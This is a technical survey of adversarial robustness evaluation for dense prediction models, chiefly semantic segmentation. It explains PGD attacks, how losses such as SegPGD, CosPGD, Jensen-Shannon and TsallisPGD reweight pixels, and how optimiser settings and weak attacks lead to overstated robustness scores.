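# Attack Strength and Robustness Claims in Dense Prediction: How Weak Attacks Overstate Adversarial Robustness

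## What a measured robustness score means for dense prediction

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. In computer vision, the alteration is usually an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern of noise that an algorithm computes for a particular image and model. The altered image can look unchanged to a person while the model's output is badly wrong. Researchers measure robustness by running such an algorithm, called an attack, on every image in a test set and scoring what the model still gets right. The score therefore depends on both the attack and the model, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

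Most methods for attacking and scoring models come from image classification, where a model gives each image one label. Dense prediction covers vision tasks with an output for every pixel or region. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class, such as road, pedestrian or sky. Depth estimation gives it a distance, and optical flow gives it a motion between two video frames. Object detection, which draws labelled boxes around objects, raises many of the same problems.

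The number of outputs is large even on ordinary test data. Cityscapes, a standard segmentation dataset, has 19 classes and consists of street scenes photographed from cars. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested models on Cityscapes images shrunk from 2048 × 1024 pixels to 1024 × 512 to save memory. Even at the smaller size, a model makes 524,288 class decisions per image.

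### What the attacker may do

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. In segmentation, the attacker usually tries to make the model assign any wrong class to as many pixels as possible. The attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, its parameters and any defence around it. This access is granted deliberately, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the reverse does not hold.

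The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the attacker. Under the common ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") rule, no colour value in the image may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and models rescale them to between 0 and 1, so papers write budgets as fractions such as 8/255. At that budget, a colour value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) describes 8/255 as general practice, although tests of undefended segmentation models go down to 0.25/255.

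Papers often call such perturbations invisible, which is doubtful at 8/255. Arnab and colleagues put the threshold of visibility at about 4/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), human participants picked out the altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255. The budget is better understood as a convention that makes the attack a well-defined problem. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but they defend it on the grounds that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

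### The attack as a search

Write x for the image, δ for the perturbation, f(x + δ)ₐ for the model's output at pixel a, and yₐ for the correct label there. L is a loss, a number that grows as the output at a pixel gets worse. In the form that Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, give, the attack tries to solve

max over δ of Σₐ L(f(x + δ)ₐ, yₐ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1].

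The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single colour value, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. For a deep network nobody can read the answer off a formula, so attacks climb towards it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard. One step of it takes the current image xₜ to the next:

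xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ Σₐ L(f(xₜ)ₐ, yₐ)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the summed loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, not the size of the effect, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget or the valid image range to the nearest permitted value. For example, if ε is 8/255, α is 2/255, and the gradient always pushes a colour value upwards from 100, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108. The attack starts from the clean image or a random point inside the budget and repeats the step anywhere from a handful to several hundred times.

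Each PGD step uses only local information, so the attack can get stuck at a perturbation where no small change increases the loss, even if a far more damaging perturbation exists within the same budget.

Adversarial training uses this search as a defence. During training, an attack perturbs the images, and the model learns from the perturbed versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem, in which the attack chooses δ to maximise the loss and training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise that same loss.

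### What the scores count

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels to which the model gives the correct class. Intersection over union (IoU) looks at one class at a time. It divides the pixels that the model correctly gives to the class by all the pixels that belong to the class, or that the model gives to it, or both:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes.

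Pixel accuracy and mIoU can differ a lot. If a scene is 90% road and 10% pedestrians, a model that labels everything road has a pixel accuracy of 90%. Its IoU is 90% for road and 0% for pedestrians, so its mIoU is 45%. Benchmarks usually pool the pixels of the whole test set before computing each class's IoU, which gives a different number from averaging image by image. Robust accuracy and robust mIoU are the same metrics computed on attacked images.

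### Why the measured score can only be too high

Let S(δ) be the model's score on the test images after an attacker has added the perturbations δ, one for each image. The true robust score is the smallest value that S(δ) takes over all the perturbations in the budget. An attack returns one particular choice, δ̂, and the evaluation reports S(δ̂). Since δ̂ is itself one of the allowed choices,

S(δ̂) ≥ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of S(δ).

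Nothing in this depends on the attack being any good. The inequality holds for random noise, and for an attack that maximised a badly chosen loss, provided that the perturbations stay within the budget. Every measured robust score is an upper bound on the true one. (For depth or flow, where the metric is an error, the sign turns round and the measured error can only be too low.)

There are far too many possible perturbations to close the gap by trying them all. At 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 permitted whole-number settings, and a 1024 × 512 image has about 1.6 million colour values. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) strictly defines robust accuracy as the fraction of images for which no successful perturbation exists. It adds that, in practice, researchers count an image as robustly classified when a set of strong attacks has failed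 on it.

Unlike sampling error, this error does not shrink as the test set grows. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains that the average loss on clean test data is an unbiased estimate of a model's expected loss, whereas the loss under a particular attack is biased below the true worst case. The paper calls the difference between the true and the measured adversarial risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

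A low score is therefore much stronger evidence of vulnerability than a high score is of robustness. If an attack leaves 3% of pixels correct, the model is vulnerable at that budget. Anyone can feed the perturbed images to the model again, and no later attack can raise this upper bound on its robustness. If an attack leaves 70% correct, the model may be robust or the attack may have searched badly. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the main leaderboard for robust classifiers. They write that a strong defence and a weak attack are indistinguishable within that procedure.

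High robustness scores have resulted from weak attacks often enough for that to be the default suspicion. Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defences for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, at a budget of 8/255. PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them, scored 75% under the original kind of evaluation and below 10% under their stronger search. An adversarially trained network scored 47% under the original kind and below 47% under the stronger search, with no exact figure given. PixelDefend had looked much the better defence under the original kind of evaluation. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and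 the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. Some of the broken defences had relied on gradient masking, where the gradients fail to guide the attack to adversarial perturbations that exist.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on the score by guaranteeing that no perturbation within the budget changes the output on given images. The true score then lies between this bound and the upper bound from the attack. But Carlini and colleagues note that verifying even modestly sized networks is often computationally intractable, and evaluations of segmentation models mostly rely on the upper bound alone.

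### Attack strength and perturbation budget

That bound is looser when the attack is weaker. Attack strength here means how close an attack comes to the worst perturbation within a given budget. The budget sets which perturbations are permitted but does not measure how well the attack searched them.

The literature uses "strength" for both how well an attack searches and how large a perturbation it is allowed. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the search, so a stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) instead describes a range of ε values as a range of attack strengths. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark covering 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, calls ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 "too strong" for studying correlations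 between segmentation models' clean and robust performance, because nearly every model fails completely at that budget.

Measurements by Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, help to distinguish the two. They attacked an undefended PSPNet, a common segmentation network, which reached 91.9% pixel accuracy on clean images from Pascal VOC, a dataset of internet photographs. Both attacks below ran for 300 iterations with the same optimiser and differ only in the loss. One uses plain cross-entropy, and the other uses a masked version that ignores pixels the network already misclassifies.

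| Budget | Accuracy left by cross-entropy attack | Accuracy left by masked attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 48.1% | 32.5% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/255 | 13.2% | 0.1% |

The budget changes down each column, and the attack strength changes across each row. At 1/255, the cross-entropy attack leaves 13.2% of pixels correct, three times what the masked attack leaves with half the budget. An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would credit an undefended model with some resistance at 0.5/255 that it does not have.

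Raising ε therefore does not fix a weak attack. A larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows, so the true score can only fall or stay the same, and the evaluator gets a loose bound on a different quantity. A better search changes the measured score without changing the true one.

An attack's iteration count is also a poor guide to its strength. Croce and Hein call it misleading because they found that the loss under PGD with a fixed step size levels off after a few iterations. An attack can also come close to the best known result on one model and fall well short on another, so Scionis and colleagues measure how close an attack is to optimal separately for each model.

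### One decision against half a million

For a classifier, the search is often short. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with a budget of 4/255 and steps of a quarter of that budget. The median image was misclassified after three steps, before any colour value could have reached the limit. There is also some evidence that PGD searches well in this setting. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from two small-image datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly. They added that this does not rule out isolated perturbations with much higher loss.

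According to Croce and colleagues, a segmentation attack has to flip 100,000 or more decisions with a single perturbation. Each colour value affects the outputs at many pixels, so a change that makes predictions wrong in one region can correct them in another. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed such reversals in *SegPGD* when an attack stopped targeting the pixels it had already fooled.

The attack's objective is also less informative in segmentation than in classification. For a classifier, as Gu and colleagues explain, a higher loss means that the image is more likely to be misclassified. In segmentation, the loss is summed over pixels and can rise while the number of misclassified pixels stays the same, because pixels that are already wrong keep adding to it. With cross-entropy, these pixels come to dominate the sum.

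An attack on a segmentation model can partly succeed on an image, which makes it hard to see that a stronger attack would do more damage. For example, an attack might make the model misclassify 60% of an image's pixels when 95% was possible. The attack appears to have worked, but the measured accuracy for that image is 35 points too high. Accuracy can be overestimated in this way on every image in the test set. With a classifier, an attack either fools the model on a given image or does not, so any overestimate comes only from the images where the attack failed.

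Early work did little to guard against overstating robustness. Arnab and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for ten steps at a budget of 8/255. Matyasko and colleagues argue that early studies that applied classification attacks to segmentation in this way created a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

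## Attack losses: why cross-entropy stalls and what replaces it

The first attacks on segmentation models took their loss, cross-entropy, from image classification. For a single pixel it equals −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Maximising it pushes p towards zero, which is enough when the attacker has only one prediction to change. A segmentation attack maximises the sum over every pixel, and the pixels the model already gets wrong contribute most to the gradient of that sum. Since 2022 several papers have proposed losses that correct this, most recently TsallisPGD (Matyasko et al., 2026).

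### The gradient of cross-entropy

A segmentation model computes K raw scores for each pixel, one per class. These are the logits, u₁ to u_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities: pₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ). If y is the correct class and p is short for its probability, the loss is

L = −log p = −u_y + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

Its derivative is p − 1 with respect to the correct class's logit and pₖ with respect to the logit of any wrong class k. The squared length of the gradient is therefore

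‖∇L‖² = (1 − p)² + Σ pₖ², where the sum runs over the wrong classes.

The wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p. The sum of their squares is smallest when all K − 1 of them are equal, which gives (1 − p)²/(K − 1). No probability exceeds 1, so each square is at most the probability itself, and the squares cannot add up to more than 1 − p. Putting both limits into the formula gives the bounds that Croce and colleagues derive:

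K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖∇L‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p).

The upper bound is loose, because the squared length is only 2(1 − p)² even if one wrong class takes all the remaining probability. Both bounds rise as p falls. The gradient is almost zero for pixels the model confidently gets right and longest for pixels it confidently gets wrong.

An attack needs the gradient with respect to the image, which the chain rule supplies:

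∇ₓ Σₐ Lₐ = Σₐ Σₖ (∂Lₐ/∂uₐₖ) · ∇ₓuₐₖ.

Pixel a's contribution to the image gradient is its logit gradient multiplied by how strongly its logits respond to changes in the image. The attacker cannot choose this response, which depends on the model, but can change the logit gradient by choosing a different loss.

Suppose a model assigns the correct class probabilities of p = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.01 at three pixels in a two-class problem. It classifies the first two correctly and already misclassifies the third. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to a pixel's logits has length √2 · (1 − p), which gives 0.14, 0.57 and 1.40. About two thirds of the total comes from the third pixel, where the attacker has nothing left to gain.

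Suppose all three pixels respond equally strongly to a single colour value. Raising it would lower p at the two correct pixels, while lowering it would lower p at the broken one. The two correct pixels together contribute 0.71 to the gradient, and the broken one contributes 1.40 in the opposite direction. PGD keeps only the sign of the sum, so it lowers the colour value, which makes the broken pixel a little more wrong and the two correct pixels safer.

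The value of the loss is misleading in the same way, because −log p is unbounded. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 on a pixel that is already misclassified adds 4.6 to the loss and changes no prediction, while flipping a pixel from p = 0.6 to p = 0.4 adds only 0.41. An attack can therefore raise the loss as much on one misclassified pixel as by flipping eleven new ones. If it returns the perturbation with the highest loss, as many attacks do, it may discard an earlier one that flipped more pixels.

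Gu and colleagues observed the effect while attacking an adversarially trained PSPNet. They tracked the loss from correctly classified and misclassified pixels separately, along with the share of all pixels misclassified (the MisRatio). Misclassified pixels accounted for most of the loss during the attack. Their attack, SegPGD, reached a higher MisRatio than PGD after the same number of iterations, even though misclassified pixels made up a smaller part of its loss.

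A cross-entropy attack keeps making progress because the correct pixels still contribute something at each step. These contributions add up over many iterations, which is why such attacks need so many, according to Gu and colleagues. Even 300 iterations can be far too few. Matyasko and colleagues attacked a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, an early adversarial training method for segmentation, on Pascal VOC at 1/255. Cross-entropy left 22.7% of pixels correct. Changing only the loss reduced this to 2.3%.

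### Replacement losses as weights

The replacements look quite different on paper, but most of them do the same kind of thing. If a loss depends only on p, the chain rule gives

∇ᵤL = w(p) · ∇ᵤL_CE, with w(p) = −p · L′(p),

where L_CE is cross-entropy and L′ is the derivative of the new loss with respect to p. At each pixel the gradient keeps the direction it had under cross-entropy, and only its length changes. Choosing a loss then amounts to choosing how much a pixel should count at each level of confidence. Cross-entropy itself has w = 1 everywhere.

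### SegPGD's schedule and CosPGD's smooth weight

SegPGD sets the weight according to whether the model currently gets the pixel right:

L = (1 − λ) Σ L_CE over correct pixels + λ Σ L_CE over broken pixels, with λ(t) = (t − 1)/2T.

Here t is the current iteration and T is the total number of iterations. At the first iteration λ is 0, so only correctly classified pixels count. Halfway through, a correctly classified pixel counts about three times as much as a misclassified one with the same cross-entropy, and by the last iteration the two count almost equally.

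Gu and colleagues found that keeping λ at 0, which ignores broken pixels throughout the attack, worked less well than the linear schedule because some broken pixels become correct again. Ignoring them is safe at the first step, when most are natural mistakes that a small perturbation rarely undoes. Constant values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 also did worse than the schedule. Logarithmic and exponential schedules did about as well as the linear one, so the exact shape of the schedule seems to matter little.

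The schedule gradually brings back the original fault as the attack proceeds. In the three-pixel example, the broken pixel's share of the total gradient length rises from zero at the first step to 40% halfway through and 66% at the end, the same share as under cross-entropy.

In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2024) criticise the schedule for this fading. They also object to the hard switch between correct and broken pixels, which lets a pixel near the decision boundary jump from one weight to the other between iterations. They measured how much the gradient changed from each step to the next while attacking DeepLabV3, another widely used segmentation network. Over 100 iterations, the changes grew under SegPGD but stayed stable under their own attack, CosPGD, whose gradient also changed direction less often.

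CosPGD multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. That works out as

w = p / √(Σₖ pₖ²).

The weights for the three example pixels are 0.99, 0.83 and 0.01. The weighting needs no schedule and does not jump at the boundary. The same idea extends to outputs such as optical flow, where no prediction is simply right or wrong.

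One of the paper's examples shows a failure that this weight can avoid. After 40 iterations, PGD and SegPGD had made DeepLabV3 assign a single class to most of an image. That class was correct for part of the image, so the prediction there was still right. CosPGD made the model assign that region a third class.

CosPGD is sensitive to a detail of its implementation, and this has affected its reputation. When Croce and colleagues re-implemented it for their own comparison, their formula used a sigmoid in place of the softmax. A sigmoid maps each logit to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other classes. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and a wrong class has 12, the softmax gives the correct class a probability below 0.001, and the pixel's weight is equally small. The sigmoid gives both classes a value close to 1 and the pixel a weight of about 0.70, so a pixel that is already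 confidently misclassified keeps most of its influence.

Their comparison also ran CosPGD and SegPGD with fixed step sizes, while their own losses used APGD, which adapts the step size. They tested a UPerNet, a more recent segmentation network, that they had adversarially trained on Pascal VOC. At 12/255, their version of CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked the released model with APGD and got 47.4% with the sigmoid and 34.6% with the softmax. Matyasko and colleagues later also measured 34.6%. About 22 points of the robustness first measured with CosPGD on this model came from how the attack was run.

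When both attacks use the same optimiser, CosPGD's advantage over SegPGD is mostly speed. On the same model and budget, CosPGD left 42.1% of pixels correct after 30 iterations, and SegPGD left 48.3%. After 300 iterations, CosPGD left 34.6% correct and SegPGD 35.9%, but SegPGD had the lower mIoU, at 11.3% against 12.7%.

### Masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

Croce and colleagues went back to the option that Gu and colleagues had rejected. Masked cross-entropy counts a pixel only while the model gets it right:

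L_MCE = 1[predicted class = y] · L_CE,

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. They acknowledge the danger that broken pixels revert, and that the attack may end up breaking and restoring the same ones in turn. The mask has a second, less obvious problem. When a pixel breaks, its loss drops out of the sum, so success lowers the very objective that the attack is meant to raise. APGD judges its progress by that objective and would take the drop for a failure. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

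Whether reversion does real harm seems to depend on the budget. The comparison by Matyasko and colleagues includes three models that Croce and colleagues had adversarially trained. On all three, masked cross-entropy left more pixels correct than SegPGD at 4/255 and 8/255, and fewer at 12/255. At 4/255 on the Pascal VOC model, it was slightly weaker than plain cross-entropy, leaving 89.2% of pixels correct compared with 89.0%. On the PSPNets, which are undefended or trained with DDC-AT, masked cross-entropy beat SegPGD at every budget.

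Croce and colleagues had offered a conjecture that fits this pattern. When the budget is large relative to the model's robustness, broken pixels lie far beyond the decision boundary and seldom cross back, so the attack can ignore them. When the budget is small, many broken pixels are barely past the boundary, and the attack has to keep them there. The conjecture would also explain part of the disagreement with Gu and colleagues, who tested the mask with PGD at a fixed step size. A fixed step is more likely to push a barely broken pixel back across the boundary than one that shrinks over time.

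The other loss that Croce and colleagues propose avoids the mask altogether. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Between the prediction P and the correct answer e, with M = (P + e)/2 as their average, it is

L_JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(e ‖ M),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another. Because e puts all its weight on one class, the result depends only on p, and the corresponding weight is

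w(p) = ½ · p · log(1 + 1/p).

As p goes to 0, so does w, so the gradient vanishes on confidently misclassified pixels without a hard cut-off. The loss never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, which limits how much any single pixel can add to the total. Croce and colleagues note that this behaviour would be a serious defect in classification, where a confidently wrong prediction would produce no gradient. They also tried their new losses for adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

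The weakness of the Jensen-Shannon loss is that its weight falls slowly as p drops, at a rate the attacker cannot adjust. In a two-class problem, a pixel at p = 0.2 is already misclassified, but its weight is more than half that of a pixel at p = 0.9. This helps when barely misclassified pixels would otherwise become correct again, and wastes effort when they would not. On the Pascal VOC model, Croce and colleagues found the Jensen-Shannon loss stronger than masked cross-entropy at 4/255, leaving 88.7% of pixels correct against 89.2%. At 12/255 it was much weaker, leaving 38.6% correct against 31.5%.

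### TsallisPGD

By 2024 there were several weights, each suited to some budgets and models. Matyasko and colleagues replaced them with a family that one number, q, controls. Their loss is the Tsallis cross-entropy,

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q),

which becomes ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 1. For any q below 1 the loss cannot exceed 1/(1 − q). The case q = 0 is especially simple: L₀ = 1 − p, so the attack maximises the total probability that the model gives to wrong classes.

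Differentiating gives L_q′(p) = −p^(−q), and the weight follows directly:

w(p) = p^(1−q).

With q = 0, the weight is p. The gradient lengths for the three example pixels change from 0.14, 0.57 and 1.40 under cross-entropy to 0.13, 0.34 and 0.01.

The parameter also determines which pixels count most. The lower bound on the squared gradient length is now proportional to p^(2(1−q)) · (1 − p)². Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − q)/p = 1/(1 − p), so the peak is at

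p* = (1 − q)/(2 − q).

The peak is at p = 0.75 for q = −2, at 0.5 for q = 0, and at about 0.33 for q = 0.5. As q approaches 1, the peak moves to 0 and the attack again favours broken pixels. The formula locates the peak of the bound. In the two-class case the bound is exact, so the formula gives the true peak.

With CosPGD's weight treated as a fixed multiplier, the weights divide the total gradient length among the example's three pixels as follows.

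| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.01 (broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| SegPGD, halfway through | 12% | 48% | 40% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 19% | 68% | 13% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| CosPGD | 22% | 75% | 2% |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 26% | 71% | 3% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 46% | 54% | 0% |

All the earlier replacements take effort away from the broken pixel, and most of it goes to the pixel at 0.6, which is already close to breaking. Only a negative q gives a large share to the pixel at 0.9. Reweighting has a limit because every weight in the table multiplies the cross-entropy gradient, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. At p = 0.999, the gradient's length is 0.0014 with two classes, and none of these weights makes it longer.

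To find the best q, Matyasko and colleagues then ran attacks with six fixed values from −3 to 1 on one adversarially trained model for each of three datasets: Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K (varied scenes with 150 object classes). No single value was best in every case. On the Pascal VOC and ADE20K models, the value that left the fewest pixels correct was 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. This trend would follow from the conjecture about reversion, since a lower q gives less weight to broken pixels and the attack can tolerate that only when the budget is large. The Cityscapes model did not follow the trend. Its best value was −2 at the smallest budget and −1 at the other two, and the best value for mIoU was different again.

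A poorly chosen q can make the attack much weaker. On the Pascal VOC model at 12/255, q = 1 left 52.4% of pixels correct, compared with 31.5% for q = −1. Taking the worst result over several values of q lowered the figure to 27.2%, but required a full attack for each value.

TsallisPGD instead changes q during a single attack. The authors tried six linear schedules on held-out validation images and chose the one with the best average rank, which raises q from −2 to 1. The weight initially peaks at p = 0.75, and the peak stays above 0.5 for the first two thirds of the run, so the attack first focuses on pixels the model classifies correctly with some confidence. The peak then moves down through the uncertain pixels to the broken ones. As in SegPGD, the last iterations are close to plain cross-entropy, which should help keep broken pixels broken. The schedule keeps SegPGD's gradual shift of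 emphasis but uses a smooth weight, like those of CosPGD and the Jensen-Shannon loss.

### The 2026 comparison

To isolate the effect of the loss, Matyasko and colleagues ran every attack with the same optimiser, APGD, using 300 iterations, one random start and the same scheme for starting at a larger radius. They tested seven models at three budgets each, 21 settings in total, and kept the schedule for q unchanged. In each setting they ranked the six attacks from strongest (1) to weakest (6). The last column below gives the result for one setting, the adversarially trained UPerNet on Pascal VOC at 12/255.

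| Loss | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | Pixels left correct, UPerNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 53.1% |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 35.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 38.4% |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 34.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 31.5% |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 30.7% |

TsallisPGD was best or tied for best on accuracy in 16 of the 21 settings and on mIoU in 13. Croce and colleagues had found the Jensen-Shannon loss stronger than CosPGD on accuracy in all 18 of their settings, but CosPGD had the better average rank in this comparison, which used the same optimiser for both and the softmax version of CosPGD.

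Average ranks don't show the size of the differences, which are small among the top-ranked attacks. TsallisPGD's largest lead over masked cross-entropy on accuracy was 2.0 points, on an ADE20K model at 8/255. Its largest deficit was 1.4 points, on the Cityscapes PSPNet trained with DDC-AT at 1/255, where CosPGD and the Jensen-Shannon loss also beat it. Its lead over plain cross-entropy reached 22 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving up plain cross-entropy, and an evaluator who already uses masked cross-entropy gains a point or two from switching to TsallisPGD.

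The error from keeping cross-entropy also varies with the budget. On the same UPerNet at 4/255, all six losses left between 88.7% and 89.2% of pixels correct. An evaluator who compared losses only at that budget would conclude that the choice hardly matters. Keeping cross-entropy at 12/255 would then overstate the model's accuracy by more than 20 points.

Cross-entropy is not always the weakest loss when the optimiser changes. Halmosi and colleagues paired it with a projected version of Adam, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each colour value. They attacked a DeepLabv3 trained on Cityscapes images perturbed by SegPGD, and measured mIoU for each image. Cross-entropy reduced mIoU to 23.1%, while the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses, run under APGD, reduced it to 25.1% and 26.2%. On an undefended DeepLabv3, their strongest attack used a different loss, the cosine similarity between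 the correct labels and the raw logits of the whole image. It reduced mIoU to 0.00%, compared with 1.39% for cross-entropy. Despite the similar name, this loss is not the one CosPGD uses, and the 2026 ranking does not include it.

### A loss for mIoU

All the losses so far treat a road pixel and a pedestrian pixel alike, which makes sense if the evaluator reports pixel accuracy. Segmentation benchmarks mostly report mIoU, where a rare class counts as much as a common one. An attack cannot easily minimise mIoU directly, because the metric pools pixels over the whole test set, so the effect of misclassifying one pixel depends on the predictions for all the other images.

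Croce and colleagues get round this with an upper bound. For a class s, removing the false positives from the denominator can only make the fraction larger:

IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s) ≤ TP_s / (TP_s + FN_s) = TP_s / N_s.

N_s is the number of pixels that truly belong to the class, so the right-hand side is the model's accuracy on that class. Averaging over the K classes gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σ_s TP_s / N_s,

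and the right-hand side is the class-balanced accuracy. In the earlier example of a scene with 90% road and 10% pedestrians, labelling everything road gives class accuracies of 100% and 0%, and so a balanced accuracy of 50%, just above the mIoU of 45%.

Unlike mIoU, the bound splits into separate contributions from each image and each pixel. A correct pixel of class s adds 1/N_s to the sum, apart from the constant 1/K, whatever the attack does elsewhere. The attack can therefore work on one image at a time with the balanced masked loss,

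L_MCE-Bal = (1/N_y) · 1[predicted class = y] · L_CE.

In the road scene, each pedestrian pixel would count nine times as much as a road pixel. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training set, so that the attack uses no information about the test set as a whole.

The bound ignores false positives, so the loss does not favor any wrong class over another. An attacker who cared only about mIoU would favor rare classes, because a few hundred stray pixels lower the IoU of a rare class more than that of a common one. Even so, the balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of the 18 settings that Croce and colleagues tested. It is less effective at lowering pixel accuracy. On the Pascal VOC UPerNet at 12/255, it reduced mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the unbalanced mask, but left 36.9% of pixels correct, compared with 31.5%.

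Matyasko and colleagues did not include the balanced loss in their 2026 ranking, so TsallisPGD's average rank of 1.57 on mIoU does not show that it is the strongest attack on that metric. Croce and colleagues tested their own losses on three of the same models, with the same optimiser and number of iterations. Two of those losses, Jensen-Shannon and the unbalanced mask, appear in both papers. On the shared models, the papers' mIoU figures for these two losses agree within 0.2 points in all but one case, where they differ by 0.9, so it is reasonable to compare the remaining results. The figures are the mIoU left after the attack.

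| Model and dataset | Budget | TsallisPGD | Balanced masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 4/255 | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 8/255 | 39.0% | 38.4% |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 12/255 | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 4/255 | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 8/255 | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 12/255 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 4/255 | 16.5% | 15.6% |
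| Segmenter, ADE20K | 8/255 | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 12/255 | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The older, balanced loss is stronger than TsallisPGD in seven of the nine settings, by up to 3 points. It is clearly weaker only on Pascal VOC at 4/255, where the unbalanced masked loss is also weak. An evaluator who wants a tight bound on mIoU should therefore run both the balanced loss and TsallisPGD. The class weight 1/N_y could also be applied to the Tsallis loss, but neither paper tested that combination.

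## Iterations, step size and starting radius

The loss determines which pixels an attack works on, while the optimiser determines how many steps the attack takes within the perturbation budget, how long they are and where the search begins. Changing these optimiser settings alone can shift a robustness score by more than twenty points and change which of two models looks more robust.

### Ten steps against a hundred

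Gu and colleagues attacked six PSPNets using ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss. They varied the number of steps while keeping the budget at 0.03 (about 8/255) and the step size at 0.01. One network had no defence, one was trained with DDC-AT, and the other four were trained adversarially on three- or seven-step PGD or SegPGD attacks. PGD3-AT, for example, is the network trained with three-step PGD. The figures are the mIoU left after the attack.

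| Training | VOC, 10 steps | VOC, 100 steps | Cityscapes, 10 steps | Cityscapes, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.21% | 3.37% | 0.96% | 0.27% |
| DDC-AT | 28.46% | 10.51% | 24.40% | 12.97% |
| PGD3-AT | 20.04% | 13.89% | 28.79% | 3.95% |
| SegPGD3-AT | 26.60% | 14.49% | 33.52% | 13.04% |
| PGD7-AT | 21.79% | 16.97% | 26.00% | 22.80% |
| SegPGD7-AT | 25.73% | 19.23% | 27.13% | 23.13% |

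On Pascal VOC, DDC-AT is the best of the five defended models after ten attack steps and the worst after a hundred. It leads PGD3-AT by 8 points at ten steps, falls behind somewhere between 20 and 40 steps, and trails by 3 points at a hundred. On Cityscapes, PGD3-AT instead leads by 4 points at ten steps, but it is already behind DDC-AT at 20 steps and trails by 9 points at a hundred.
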